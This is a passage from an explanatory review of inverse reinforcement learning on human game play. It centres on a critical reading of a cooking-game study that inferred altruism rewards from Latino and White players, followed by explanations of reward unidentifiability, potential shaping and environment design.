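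The same algorithm inferred both of the weak player's reward functions from the same two games, yet a program trained on one touched many more targets than a program trained on the other. It is therefore hard to say that either function describes what he found rewarding.

Rucker and colleagues are cautious about this themselves. They mention Albert Bandura's Bobo doll experiment, in which children who had watched an adult attack an inflatable doll tended to do the same. Many people take it as evidence that behaviour does not always come from seeking a reward. If so, watching someone may never reveal what they find rewarding. Rucker and colleagues prefer to think of inferred rewards as "information about behavior".

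### Recent work on style, preference and opportunity

Cilan and Özgövde (2025), in *UBCL*, discuss two applications of IRL to human play in their review of earlier work: the *World of Warcraft* study and one on simulated football. They object that the approach needs a lot of human data and makes it hard to produce a chosen style of play. Their method trains agents to reach set levels of measured behaviours, such as aggressiveness and cooperation, without human recordings. This is useful for testing a game, but it does not address why people play as they do.

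Yan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Scouting By Reward*, learned a separate reward for each of five professional players of the shooting game *Counter-Strike 2*, to help clubs find recruits who play like a particular star. Given 50 short clips with the names removed, their system identified the right player 84% of the time, while four professional analysts averaged 57%. The analysts were better at ranking how closely each clip resembled a player's style. The test was small and used a single map, and some distinctive weapon decorations remained visible. The reward measures resemblance to the star, based on how confident a discriminator is that a move came from that player. A sufficiently distinctive bad habit would therefore earn a high reward, even if the star wanted to break it.

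In their survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) warn against mistaking results of this kind for evidence about preferences. Predicting a move, inferring a preference and estimating what someone experienced each need to be checked against different evidence. One chess model they describe, Maia4All, adapts to an individual from about 20 games and predicts 53.2% of that person's moves, compared with 51.4% for an earlier model that uses only the player's level. This shows that players have recognisable habits but doesn't explain them. Luo and colleagues also cite work in which a style computed from behaviour did not predict the style that players attributed to themselves. They count validated player modelling among the less established parts of the field.

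Other players complicate the inference further, since someone may stay out of the arena because the opponents are too strong and return when they leave. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) argues that a reward learned in such settings need not be the true one, as long as it preserves the strategic consequences that matter when someone uses it. This makes sense for anticipating an opponent's next move, but not for finding out what the opponent values.

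Since nobody can look up a real player's motives, Lu, Yuan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Asking*, built artificial players with known traits for a shooting game and had language models estimate those traits from written records of play. The better model's estimates of the tendency to collect items had a rank correlation of 0.43 with the true values. The correlation was low because items mostly appeared when a player destroyed enemies, so an artificial player that rarely fought had little chance to collect them, however strong its tendency. In a level with plenty of items, the correlation rose to 0.92. Simpler statistical methods also did well there, so the opportunity to collect mattered more than the choice of method.

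Lu and colleagues also ran a pilot with 12 people. Levels built from a participant's behaviour led to higher ability scores than levels built from a questionnaire, but the scores came from the same language-model system that had analysed the behaviour. The pilot therefore provides very little evidence about whether the system had correctly inferred anyone's preferences.

A machine that takes part in the game can create the missing opportunities itself. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) had robots steer people towards moments when different goals would lead to different next actions. This identified people's goals earlier and more accurately than the comparison methods did in a shared cooking task and a game of hide-and-seek. But the robot finds those moments by comparing what a person would do under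 each possible goal, so someone has to supply the list of possible goals first.

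## The cooking-game experiment on learning altruism

In the kitchen game that Oliveira and colleagues built, the left-hand cook can put each onion they pick up into a pot or give it to their partner. The rules create this situation every few seconds, so nobody has to steer players towards a revealing choice.

The idea came from research on small children. Andrew Meltzoff, a University of Washington psychologist and co-author of the study, had worked with Rodolfo Cortes Barragan on how altruism develops. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Joseph, 2025) reports that they found signs of altruism at 19 months and that children raised in Latino American culture were especially generous. Meltzoff wondered whether a machine could pick up a community's habits as a child does. Earlier research had also described Latino Americans as more collectivist, on average, than White Americans, so he and his colleagues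 expected Latino adults to share more in the game. They wanted to know whether IRL could learn the difference.

### Three rounds with an unlucky partner

Between November 2021 and September 2022, the researchers recruited 300 adults in the United States through three online platforms. 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino, a label the researchers use for anyone with roots in Latin America. A tutorial taught the players to move around, carry ingredients to the stove and deliver a soup, and they could not continue until they had done all three. The researchers' list of these skills does not include leaving an onion on the shared square, which they call the cooperation bridge, so some players who never shared may not have known that they could.

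Each person then played three 60-second rounds:

1. In Round 1 the player had the left side, with the short walk. The partner was a computer program, which called for help every time it passed the bridge empty-handed. An exclamation mark on the bridge signalled the call.
2. In Round 2 the player moved to the right side, with the long walk. A random half of the players had a partner that left onions on the bridge for them. The others had a partner that cooked only for itself.
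3. In Round 3 the player went back to the left side, and the partner called for help as before.

Every player had the same program as a partner in Round 1, so differences in sharing can't have come from some partners being more likeable than others. But Oliveira and colleagues did not measure whether players suspected that their partner was a program. Players might well have suspected it, because the partner asked for help at exactly the same spot each time. If one group suspected it more than the other, the two groups could have shared different amounts without differing in how they treat people.

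Each player received $2 for about ten minutes, whatever the score, so giving away an onion meant fewer points but not less money. By contrast, in *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez paid players of a fully cooperative Overcooked game an extra $0.20 for each dish their team delivered. If Oliveira and colleagues had paid that much for a player's own soups, each onion given away would have cost about 7 cents. They acknowledge that the lack of such a payment may have widened the difference between their two groups.

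### A small difference between two varied groups

The main measure was the number of onions a player shared for each soup delivered. In Round 1, Latino players shared about one onion for every four soups, and White players about one for every seven.

| Group | Players | Women | Onions shared per soup, average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latino | 110 | 51.8% | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| White | 190 | 77.9% | 0.14 | 0.21 |

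If the groups really shared equally, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand studies. But players within each group differed from one another far more than the groups did. The gap of 0.10 between the groups is less than half of either group's standard deviation, which measures how widely players spread around their group's average. The standard deviations are also larger than the averages. Since nobody can share fewer than zero onions, this means that sharing was lopsided, and probably most players shared little or nothing while a few shared a lot.

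*Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports a gap in sharing of 0.40 standard deviations between the two groups. If sharing followed a bell curve, which is only a rough approximation, the groups' distributions would overlap by about 84%. A randomly chosen Latino player would share more than a randomly chosen White player about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups were identical.

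The published statistics also imply that group membership accounts for slightly less than 4% of the variation in sharing. The preprint reports that a model that adds gender, age and political orientation explains only 8%. Knowing a player's group is therefore almost no help in predicting how much that player will share.

Gender complicates the comparison, because the White group had many more women, and women shared less than men in Round 1. Oliveira and colleagues describe the gender difference both as "about 10%" and as double the difference between the cultural groups, but they don't make clear how these fit together. The extra men in the Latino group would account for about a quarter of the gap between the groups if the 10% means 0.10 onions per soup, and about half if men shared 0.20 more, which is double the gap in the table.

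Latino players still shared significantly more after the researchers controlled for gender, age and political orientation, so gender probably does not explain the whole difference. But the researchers trained the machine on the players' actual records, which were not adjusted for gender, so what it learned from the Latino group came partly from that group having more men.

By Round 3 the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. The partner's behavior in Round 2 had a larger effect. Players whose partner had helped them shared "two times more" onions per soup in Round 3 than in Round 1, probably meaning twice as many. Players who had received no help shared about as much as before.

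Players were randomly assigned to receive help or not, so this is the study's strongest evidence of causation. Oliveira and colleagues tested the change in each half separately and did not directly compare the two changes, but the contrast is large (*p* < 0.0001 for players who got help and *p* = 0.44 for the rest). The reason for the change is less certain. Players may have been grateful, or the help may have changed their idea of how people behave in this game. The helpful partner, unlike the selfish one, had also demonstrated how to use the bridge.

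Any of these explanations makes it harder to treat sharing in Round 1 as a settled cultural value. One minute with a helpful partner changed how much people shared by about the same factor that separated the two groups. A program trained on Round 3 would probably have inferred different rewards for the same people.

### From onions to a reward function

The researchers trained the machine only on Round 1. They divided each player's record into short traces, each beginning when the player picked up an onion and ending when the onion went onto the bridge or into the player's own pot. They also removed the moments when the player stood still, which removed any evidence that someone had hesitated before giving. This left 2,958 traces, 476 (16%) of which ended at the bridge.

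These counts are hard to reconcile with the averages in the table. The other 2,482 onions were enough for at most 827 soups, so players overall shared at least 0.58 onions per soup, more than twice the Latino average. People who shared onions but delivered no soup in Round 1 might account for some of the discrepancy, since their ratio of onions to soups is undefined. Oliveira and colleagues do not explain how they counted them.

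The next step was to describe each moment of a trace by 18 numbers:

- six for the player's position relative to the onion store, the bridge and the stove;
- four for the direction the player was facing;
- four for whether the player was on particular squares of the shortest path to the stove with an onion in hand;
- four yes-or-no values, for whether the player had an onion, whether there were onions in the pot, whether there was an onion on the bridge and whether the other cook had an onion.

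The researchers chose these features by judgement and adjusted them based on the training results. None of the features records the partner's calls for help, the two scores or the time left. The program could therefore infer much the same rewards from a player who shared only when asked as from one who shared just as often regardless of the calls.

The experiment used deep maximum-entropy IRL. The neural network, with a single layer of 200 units between the 18 inputs and the reward, had about 4,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 360 million in the Google Maps model.

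For each guess at the reward, the researchers used proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to find a policy through trial and error. They judged each policy by how closely its movements matched the players'.

They did this four times to get four reward functions. One came from the Latino players' traces and one from the White players'. The other two were reference points, one based on sharing every onion and the other on sharing none.

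To compare the four, Oliveira and colleagues defined a sharing ratio:

sharing ratio = average reward per step on the way to sharing ÷ average reward per step on the way to cooking.

The researchers first rescaled the rewards to run from 0 to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three steps of a trip to the bridge have rewards of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, for an average of 0.5. If the steps of a trip to the pot average 0.625, the sharing ratio is 0.5 / 0.625, or 0.8. A higher ratio means the reward function favours sharing more relative to cooking.

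The ratio was highest for the always-sharing function, followed by the Latino, White and never-sharing functions. Even the never-sharing function had a ratio above zero, because the two kinds of trip have some features in common, such as carrying an onion.

This order matches the players' behaviour, which is good evidence that the method learned something about the difference between the groups. But the ratio compares rewards and does not measure how often a trained agent gives onions away. The University of Washington announced that the agent trained on Latino players' data gave away more onions than the other. The paper supports this with the ratio and an illustrated example of each agent's play, one showing an onion shared and the other an onion cooked. It does not test whether the gap between the ratios would remain if the researchers retrained the networks or recruited different players,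 and it might not, because the two groups overlap so much.

Both groups' reward functions gave a high reward for having onions in the pot, which the game requires. The Latino group's function gave more reward than the White group's for an onion on the bridge and for the other cook having an onion.

Oliveira and colleagues regard the second of these as directly related to altruism, but the way they cut the traces makes it hard to interpret. A trace ends when the player puts the onion down, so it can't show the partner picking that onion up. Any onion the partner carries during a trace must have come from an earlier gift or from the partner's own store. The reward for this feature therefore depends on what the partner happened to be carrying while the player walked to the bridge or the stove, so it is fairly weak evidence that players wanted the partner to have onions.

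### The same rewards in six new kitchens

To test whether the rewards would transfer, the researchers designed six new layouts by moving the onion store, the counters and the player's starting position. Sharing an onion takes fewer steps than cooking it in three of the layouts, about the same number in one and more in two. Without further training, the Latino reward function produced a higher sharing ratio than the White one in all six. Both ratios were fairly high in the three layouts where sharing takes fewer steps, as they were in the original kitchen, where the bridge is also closer than the pot.

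The consistency is encouraging but not very surprising, because a function that gives more reward to an onion on the bridge will usually favour more sharing, wherever the bridge is. The study has no recordings of people in the new layouts to check the ratios against. Real players might have stopped sharing when the bridge was far away, or the difference between the groups might have disappeared, as it largely had by Round 3 in the original kitchen.

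### From onions to money

In the most ambitious test, which Oliveira and colleagues added after the 2023 preprint, the agent decides at each of 100 steps whether to keep its money or donate one unit. It starts with 5 units, and another agent starts with 2. At each step, both pay 1 unit in expenses, or 2 units a fifth of the time. Every 6, 8 or 10 steps, the first agent receives a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units, and the other receives 2.

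The kitchen's features do not apply to money, so the researchers translated two of them by hand. "Other agent has onion" became "other agent has the resource", and "onions in pot" became "I have the resource". The agent's reward for having money of its own was 1 in every version. Its reward for the other agent having money came from the kitchen:

| Version of the agent | Reward when the other agent has money |
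|---|---|
| Never shares | 0 |
| White players | 0.08 |
| Latino players | 0.27 |
| Always shares | 1 |

The researchers also added a penalty of 1, not learned from anyone's play, whenever the agent's own balance fell to zero. The Latino figure is more than three times the White one, although Latino players had shared only about 1.7 times as many onions per soup. The two figures therefore do not directly measure how much more one group shared, let alone how much more it cared about others.

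A different translation would have been just as reasonable. One of the 18 original numbers recorded whether the player had an onion, which seems a closer match for "I have the resource" than onions in a pot. Another, the one most directly connected with giving, recorded whether there was an onion on the bridge, but the money task has no equivalent. The tasks also differ in what the giver loses. The onion store never ran out, so players who shared lost only time, whereas an agent that donates loses money it will need for its own expenses. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that handmade features can introduce bias.

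The translated features are also binary, so the agent gets the same reward whether the other agent has 1 unit or 50. A gift can therefore increase the donor's reward only by keeping the other agent from zero. As a simplified example, suppose that one donated unit keeps the other agent above zero for one extra step, and ignore discounting. The gift then adds 0.08 to the donor's total under the White reward and 0.27 under the Latino reward. But giving up the unit might later leave the donor at zero for a step, which would lower its total by 2, because it would lose a reward of 1 and receive a penalty of 1. Donating is worthwhile if the chance of this is below 4% under the White reward or 13.5% under the Latino reward.

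The agent with the larger number should therefore donate in more situations, and over 100 episodes it did donate more often on average. The result was the same when the researchers doubled the episode length or changed the chance of a large expense. They did not report trying other translations of the features or a different penalty.

Both agents tended to donate more when they had plenty of money and the other agent had run out. The yes-or-no feature is enough to produce this pattern, which looks like a response to need, because a gift to an agent that already has money adds nothing to the immediate reward. The agent has no preference for equality and would be satisfied with 100 units for itself and 1 for the other agent.

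The donor also has very little to spare. On average across the possible salaries and intervals, it receives about 1.25 units per step and spends 1.2, while the other agent receives about 0.25 and spends 1.2. The donor would have to give nearly one unit at every step to keep the other agent solvent. The left-hand cook, by contrast, had an unlimited supply of onions a few steps away.

In the money test, an agent with a higher reward for someone else's money gives more away, as anyone would expect. The test does not establish that the kitchen rewards describe how Latino and White people treat money, because the researchers collected no data from people facing the same choice, though they suggest doing so in future. The researchers also cite a finding that Maasai men played an economic game differently when it was presented in terms of a local gift-giving tradition, so they are aware that generosity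 may not carry over neatly from one setting to another.

### Would copying have worked as well?

A program that copied each group's actions would also produce one agent that shares more and one that shares less. Oliveira and colleagues accept this but reply that a reward can transfer to tasks where a copied policy cannot, perhaps even to one as different as the task with money. This is a good argument for IRL in general, but they did not train a copying program for comparison. They also had no data on how people behave in the new tasks, so they could not measure which approach would have come closer to what people do.

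Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, did compare the two approaches, in another simplified Overcooked kitchen. They used simulated chefs, so they knew exactly what each one was trying to achieve. When two chefs work together, the first chef's total reward is

*R*₁ = *r*₁ + *λ*₁ *r*₂,

where *r*₁ is the chef's own reward, *r*₂ is the partner's and *λ*₁ is the chef's altruism. A chef with *λ* = 0 ignores the partner, one with *λ* = 1 values both rewards equally, and one with a negative *λ* is better off when the partner does badly.

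Three chefs worked two at a time. One got its own reward from delivering soups, one from cooking and one from both. All were selfish or slightly hostile, with *λ* between −0.25 and 0. The learning programs had to use 1,000 recordings to produce a new partner with any chosen level of altruism, including levels that none of the chefs had demonstrated. Villin and Dimitrakakis then compared how well a chef did with this partner and with an ideal partner given everyone's true rewards.

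Copying gave the largest error in the chef's results, 0.548. Learning rewards from recordings of a single pair reduced the error to 0.330, and learning from all three pairs reduced it to 0.025. This supports Oliveira and colleagues' argument that rewards transfer where copied behaviour does not, although the rewards transferred well only when the program had data on each chef with more than one partner. With one pair, it is hard to separate what a chef wants for itself from how it feels about the other chef. When another reward-learning method used a single pair, raising the partners' intended altruism did not make them more helpful, and some did more harm.

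Oliveira and colleagues trained their machine on players who all had the same partner program, so the rewards it learned may have a similar problem. Observing each player with several partners might help, but people are less predictable than simulated chefs. Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that a chef is equally altruistic towards everyone and that the chefs know one another's rewards. But in the cooking study, a single round of help changed how much people shared.

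### How far the claims go

Oliveira and colleagues describe their work more cautiously in the published paper than in their 2023 preprint. In the preprint, they referred to "moral machines" and said that, to their knowledge, this was the first demonstration that AI agents could potentially keep learning values from the people around them. The published paper drops both phrases and calls the work a proof of concept. It also states that the study covered only two groups and one kind of altruism, in a game with one obvious way to be kind, and that the results may not apply to complicated situations outside the game.

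Rajesh Rao, the senior author, said in the University of Washington announcement that he expects the approach to scale with more data from more cultures. He suggested that a company could use it to teach a model a culture's values before releasing the model there. That may be possible, but an experiment with 4,000 adjustable numbers and one-minute rounds is little evidence for it. San Diego State University's *A new way to teach AI cultural values* (2026) adds that the researchers want such systems to respond to context instead of categorising individuals or reinforcing stereotypes. This is important because the two groups overlapped in how much they shared, so an agent that expected every Latino player to share more than every White player would often be wrong.

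Nobody seems to have independently replicated the study or published criticism of it in the ten months since it appeared in *PLOS One*. The researchers have released their code and data, so others could retrain the networks on different samples of the players, or on groups with the same proportion of women, without recruiting anyone. Testing the keep-or-donate prediction would require new participants. Oliveira and colleagues write that if Latino and White players do not differ in that task the way the agents did, the AI is "culturally misaligned".

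## Why many reward functions fit the same play

Oliveira and colleagues reported one reward function for each group of players, but many others would have fitted the same recordings. This would be true even if every player had always chosen the best action for what they wanted.

The simplest reward function that fits any play is zero everywhere, since it makes all play optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it still fits after any number of experiments. A player who wants nothing might behave exactly like one who wants something, so no method can reliably recognise both. Amin and Singh therefore only require a method to identify the rewards of players who do want something.

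Boltzmann rationality rules out the zero reward, because a player who wanted nothing would then choose at random, and few people play at random. But Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that infinitely many other rewards remain. Pick any number *v*(*s*) as the value of each state to the player. With *β* set to 1, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed play:

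*r*(*s*, *a*) = log *π*(*a* | *s*) + *v*(*s*) − *γ* E[*v*(*s′*)].

Many reward functions fit the same play because there are more unknown rewards than the play can determine. A game with 1,000 states and six actions in each has 6,000 rewards to find. Even perfect knowledge of the player's choice probabilities gives only 5,000 independent numbers, because the six probabilities in each state must add up to 1. This leaves 1,000 degrees of freedom in the rewards.

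Setting every *v*(*s*) to zero leaves a reward of log *π*(*a* | *s*). This reward describes a player who never thinks ahead and likes each action according to how often they take it. For someone who cooks 84 onions and shares 16, the reward is −0.17 for cooking and −1.83 for sharing. Rawat and Rust use this reward as a warning because it fits any record of play perfectly but adds no information to it.

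### The same play with a different motive

The free numbers can change the motive that a reward function suggests. In 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues described a way of altering rewards, now known as potential shaping, that leaves the best policy unchanged:

*R′*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + *γ*Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*).

Here Φ gives each state an arbitrary number, its potential. The player gains the discounted potential of a state on entering it and loses the potential on leaving. The loss comes one step later, so discounting makes the two cancel exactly. If the potential is zero when the round ends, adding these terms changes the total discounted reward by −Φ(*s*₀), where *s*₀ is the starting state, whatever the player does. The gaps between the values of different actions therefore stay the same, so even a player who chooses inconsistently, as in the Boltzmann model, would behave the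 same way under both rewards.

Suppose that *γ* is 0.9 and that a player holding an onion can either cook it for an immediate reward of 5 or leave it on the shared square for no immediate reward. If the player leaves it, the partner always returns the favour on the next step, which gives the player a reward of 10. Let the state in which the partner returns the favour have a potential of 10, and every other state a potential of 0.

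| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking the onion | 5 | 5 |
| Leaving the onion on the square | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| Getting the favour back | 10 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 |
| Value of sharing, seen from the start | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 + 0 = 9 |

Both reward functions lead the player to share, but the first describes someone who gives to get something back, and the second describes someone who enjoys giving and doesn't care about the favour. No amount of recorded play from this kitchen can distinguish the two.

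The two would lead to different play with a new partner who never returns favours. Sharing would be worth nothing to the first player, who would start cooking instead. A machine that had learned a reward of 9 for leaving an onion on the square would keep sharing. Someone who knew where the 9 came from could recalculate it for the new partner and get zero, but the machine has only the number. Rawat and Rust explain that a self-driving car could fail in the same way if it learned its rewards in a city and then drove on rural roads.

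Some researchers avoid the problem by assuming that rewards depend only on the state, not the action. If each action also has only one possible outcome, adversarial IRL can in theory recover the reward up to a constant. Rawat and Rust describe a test in which Justin Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged ant. A policy from generative adversarial imitation learning failed completely, but the ant learned a new crawling gait when trained on the reward from adversarial IRL. Assuming that only the state matters seems reasonable for an ant's movement but less so for generosity, because people may care about the act of giving as well as where the onion ends up.

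### Ambiguity that another kitchen can remove

Amin and Singh separate ambiguity about units from ambiguity about what the player wants. They call the first representational. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, changes nothing about the best behaviour in any environment of the kind they study. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four squares of a maze are equivalent to 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. Amin and Singh consider this difference superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents. (Adding a constant does matter if the player can prolong the game, since a longer game then collects more of it, but the cooking rounds all last 60 seconds.)

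Representational ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of play, but it can affect arithmetic that researchers do with the rewards. Adding 1 to every reward would raise the earlier sharing ratio from 0.8 (0.5 / 0.625) to 0.92 without changing any moves. Oliveira and colleagues' rescaling prevents this, and Amin and Singh rescale rewards similarly. But rescaling is only a convention, and it can't show that the best outcome in the kitchen mattered equally to both groups.

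Amin and Singh call it experimental ambiguity when reward functions that fit the play in one environment would lead to different play in another. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to square *x*. It may be rewarded only at *x*, or it may also get a smaller reward at *y*, a square on some of the shortest routes. Moving the walls shows that *y* is rewarding too. Another maze shows that the agent prefers *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most four, which gives an idea of how rewarding each is.

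A researcher with complete control over the environment could place 1,000 states on a reward scale from 0 to 1, to within 0.01, with about 27 experiments. The researcher would first arrange the states in pairs and let the agent choose which of each pair to stay in, halving the number of candidates for the best state each time. The worst state could be found in the same way. Then, for every other state, the agent would choose between staying there and taking a lottery between the best and worst states, and the researcher would adjust the odds until the two were about equally attractive. Amin and Singh acknowledge that such control is unrealistic, and no kitchen game could let a player jump from any arrangement of onions to any other.

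Cao and colleagues show that two environments can be enough to determine the reward up to a constant, if the effects of actions differ sufficiently between them and the player's choice probabilities are known exactly. Watching the same player under two different discount factors also works. A game designer can't change how patient people are, but announcing that the round has, say, a 5% chance of ending at every step would have much the same effect as lowering the discount factor, if players understood the odds.

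### What economists settle by assumption

Economists have the same problem when they use dynamic discrete choice models to infer preferences from sequences of decisions. As Rawat and Rust explain, a common solution is to assume that the reward for one action in each state is already known. In the game with 1,000 states, this assumption supplies the 1,000 missing numbers. For example, a 2026 study by Lee, Sudhir and Wang estimated the reward readers of serial fiction get from each episode by assuming that someone who quits gets a reward of zero from then on.

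In the kitchen, standing still may be restful when the partner is busy and uncomfortable when the partner is calling for help. If an analyst makes the natural choice of giving it a reward of zero in both cases, the program has to account for the discomfort by assigning higher rewards to everything else the player could do when the partner calls, including giving an onion away.

Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous", because the model can fit the data perfectly even when the assumption is wrong. They add that some counterfactuals, or predictions about new conditions, are still correct. A wrong assumption of this kind produces a reward that differs from the true one by potential shaping, so the example of the returned favour shows which predictions remain correct.

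Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each onion cooked and changes nothing else. Cooking is then worth 8 under both reward functions and sharing is worth 9, so both still predict sharing. With a bonus of 5, both predict cooking. The predictions agree because the bonus has a known size and actions have the same effects. They may disagree if the designer scales an existing reward. If returned favours become half as valuable, sharing is worth 4.5 under the original reward, which predicts cooking, but 9 under the shaped one, which still predicts sharing. They may also disagree if actions have new effects, as with the partner who never returns favours.

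Researchers can check such predictions against an experiment, if they have one. Rawat and Rust cite Todd and Wolpin (2006), who estimated a model from the control group of a field experiment and used it to accurately predict how the treatment group's behaviour would change.

### Three reasons for sharing an onion

A game designer can do better than assume an answer, by building kitchens in which different motives lead to different actions. A player in the cooking game might share an onion because they care about the partner's score, because they want the calls for help to stop, or because they hope the partner will return the favour. In the original kitchen, all three motives could lead to the same action. Three new versions would separate them:

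- The partner's pot stays full until the end of the round, but the partner keeps calling. Another onion can't add to the partner's score. It would still stop the call, and the partner might still remember it as a favour.
- The partner needs onions but never calls. The player can see the partner's empty pot, so the need is as clear as before.
- The player knows that this is the last round and that the partner has no way of returning a favour. The partner still needs onions and still calls.

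The table shows what a player with only one of these motives would do. The last column gives invented results for a player with all three.

| Kitchen | Care for the partner's score | Wish to stop the calls | Hope of a return | Onions shared out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | shares | shares | shares | 16 |
| Partner's pot is full | stops | shares | shares | 8 |
| Silent partner | shares | stops | shares | 15 |
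| Last round | shares | shares | stops | 10 |

If the motives simply add up and *β* is 1, then in the original kitchen

ln(shared / cooked) = care + quiet + return − cost,

where the cost is what the player loses by not cooking the onion. With 16 onions shared and 84 cooked, the left side is −1.66. The original kitchen determines only this total, so it is consistent with any mixture of the three motives.

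Each new kitchen removes one motive. When the partner's pot is full, the left side falls to −2.44, so care for the partner's score contributes 0.78. The same subtraction gives 0.54 for hope of a return and 0.08 for the wish to stop the calls. The cost must then be 3.06. A different *β* would scale all four numbers equally, so care would still count nearly one and a half times as much as hope of a return.

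Real motives may not simply add up. Someone who dislikes being nagged might share less when the partner calls and more when the partner is silent. The changes can also have side effects, since players may be tired by the last round or assume that a silent partner doesn't want help. A designer could check for some of this by combining the changes, for example by making the partner silent in the last round. If the motives add up, the left side should then be −2.27, or about nine onions shared out of 100.

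### Letting the program choose the next layout

A researcher with hundreds of possible layouts can use a program to decide which one to try next. Amin and Singh tested this with simulated agents in 100-square mazes. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. After each maze, their program searched for the one likely to rule out the most remaining reward functions.

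After 25 mazes, the largest error for any square averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. An error of 0.97 could make a square worth 1 look almost worthless. With only one maze, the error was above 5 even for the best maze and settings the researchers found. For these results, the program had unusually good data because it was given what the agent would do from every square.

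In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) instead choose the environment where acting on the current reward estimate would fall furthest short of the best achievable reward, on average across the reward functions that remain plausible. This avoids using demonstrations to learn details that would never affect behaviour. In a maze with three goals and some lava to avoid, the method identified all three goals and the lava after three rounds of two demonstrations each. In a fixed maze, the demonstrator always went to the nearest goal, so the demonstrations never revealed the other two. Random mazes also failed to reveal all the goals, partly because some of them had no solution.

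The advantage is less clear in harder tasks. Kleine Buening and colleagues also compared methods on a continuous maze and three simulated robots, giving each method 50 demonstrations. They tested each method in environments where it had seen no demonstrations. In the table, 0 is the performance of a random policy and 100 is that of the demonstrator.

| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment | Behaviour cloning, one environment |
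|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 | 22 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 | −6 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 | −14 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 | 130 |

In all four tasks, choosing the environments gave better results than using only one, but it beat random choice in only two. In the other two, random choice did slightly better, by less than the margin of error. So there is good evidence for using several environments, but weaker evidence for choosing them carefully. Copying did best in Swimmer, where the demonstrated movements still worked when gravity and the robot's body changed.

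Villin and colleagues recommend trying every available environment in turn before choosing between them, because an early reward estimate may be too poor to identify the most informative one. Their method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. They prove that its error shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments are available. The main guarantee assumes that the demonstrator chooses optimally and with a known degree of randomness.

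Most earlier methods for active inverse reinforcement learning asked a person for one action in one state at a time. In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) instead choose starting situations and ask the person to demonstrate a longer sequence of actions from each. This would suit a cooking game better, since stopping play to ask for a single move would change the experience. But they tested this only in simple grid worlds.

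Adding demonstrators can also narrow the possibilities. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) start with a stated limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best behaviour, then keep every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. A new demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it, and one who tries actions that nobody else has tried is especially useful. However, the method assumes that everyone pursues the same reward with different degrees of success. In a study of altruism, researchers want to know whether people's rewards differ, so they can't combine the players in this way.

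Even when a demonstrator is trying to help the machine learn, many reward functions can still fit the play if everything happens in one environment. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) makes this criticism of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a machine act together and the person can try to reduce the machine's uncertainty.

### What new layouts leave open

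Like the *World of Warcraft* study, the calculation with four kitchens works only for motives that someone has thought to include. Suppose the player also wants to look generous to whoever reads the data. This motive is present in all four kitchens, so subtracting one result from another removes it. The program would mistake it for a weaker reluctance to give up an onion, and so underestimate how much the player cares about soup. A designer could test for this motive by making some rounds anonymous, but would first have to suspect it.

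Even a complete list of the motives at work in the kitchen would leave some ambiguity. Amin and Singh prove their strongest result for environments that share a single fixed set of states. A designer can move the onions, silence the partner or announce a last round, but none of these changes brings the player's rent or a sick neighbour into the game. A reward function that values helping anyone who needs it and one that values helping only when it takes a few seconds could give the same number to every situation that any version of the kitchen can produce. Villin and colleagues point out that no number of demonstrations provides information about rewards in states that nobody can reach. A machine could therefore learn either reward function from the same players, and the difference would appear only when the machine had something more valuable to give away than anything in the game.

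## Telling a player's goals from a player's mistakes

The calculation with four kitchens could separate motives only because it assumed a rule for how players choose. Players may follow some other rule, and their mistakes may have a pattern. A player who shares an onion only when their own pot is full, and cooks the rest, may not care much about the partner. Or they may care a great deal but be too busy watching their own pot to notice the partner's, or wrongly believe that the partner has plenty of onions. A good assistant would point out the partner's empty pot to a player who cared and had missed it, but would probably leave an indifferent player alone.

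### Every reward fits some way of choosing

Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), use the word "planner" for whatever connects the things people want with the things they do. A planner *p* is a function that takes a reward function *R* and returns a policy *π*:

*p*(*R*) = *π*.

A perfect planner returns the best policy for any reward. The Boltzmann rule with a fixed *β* is another planner, and others can include impatience, forgetfulness, false beliefs or a tendency to panic when time is short. A pair (*p*, *R*) of a planner and a reward is called a decomposition of the observed policy if it produces that policy. The observer's task is to find the right decomposition.

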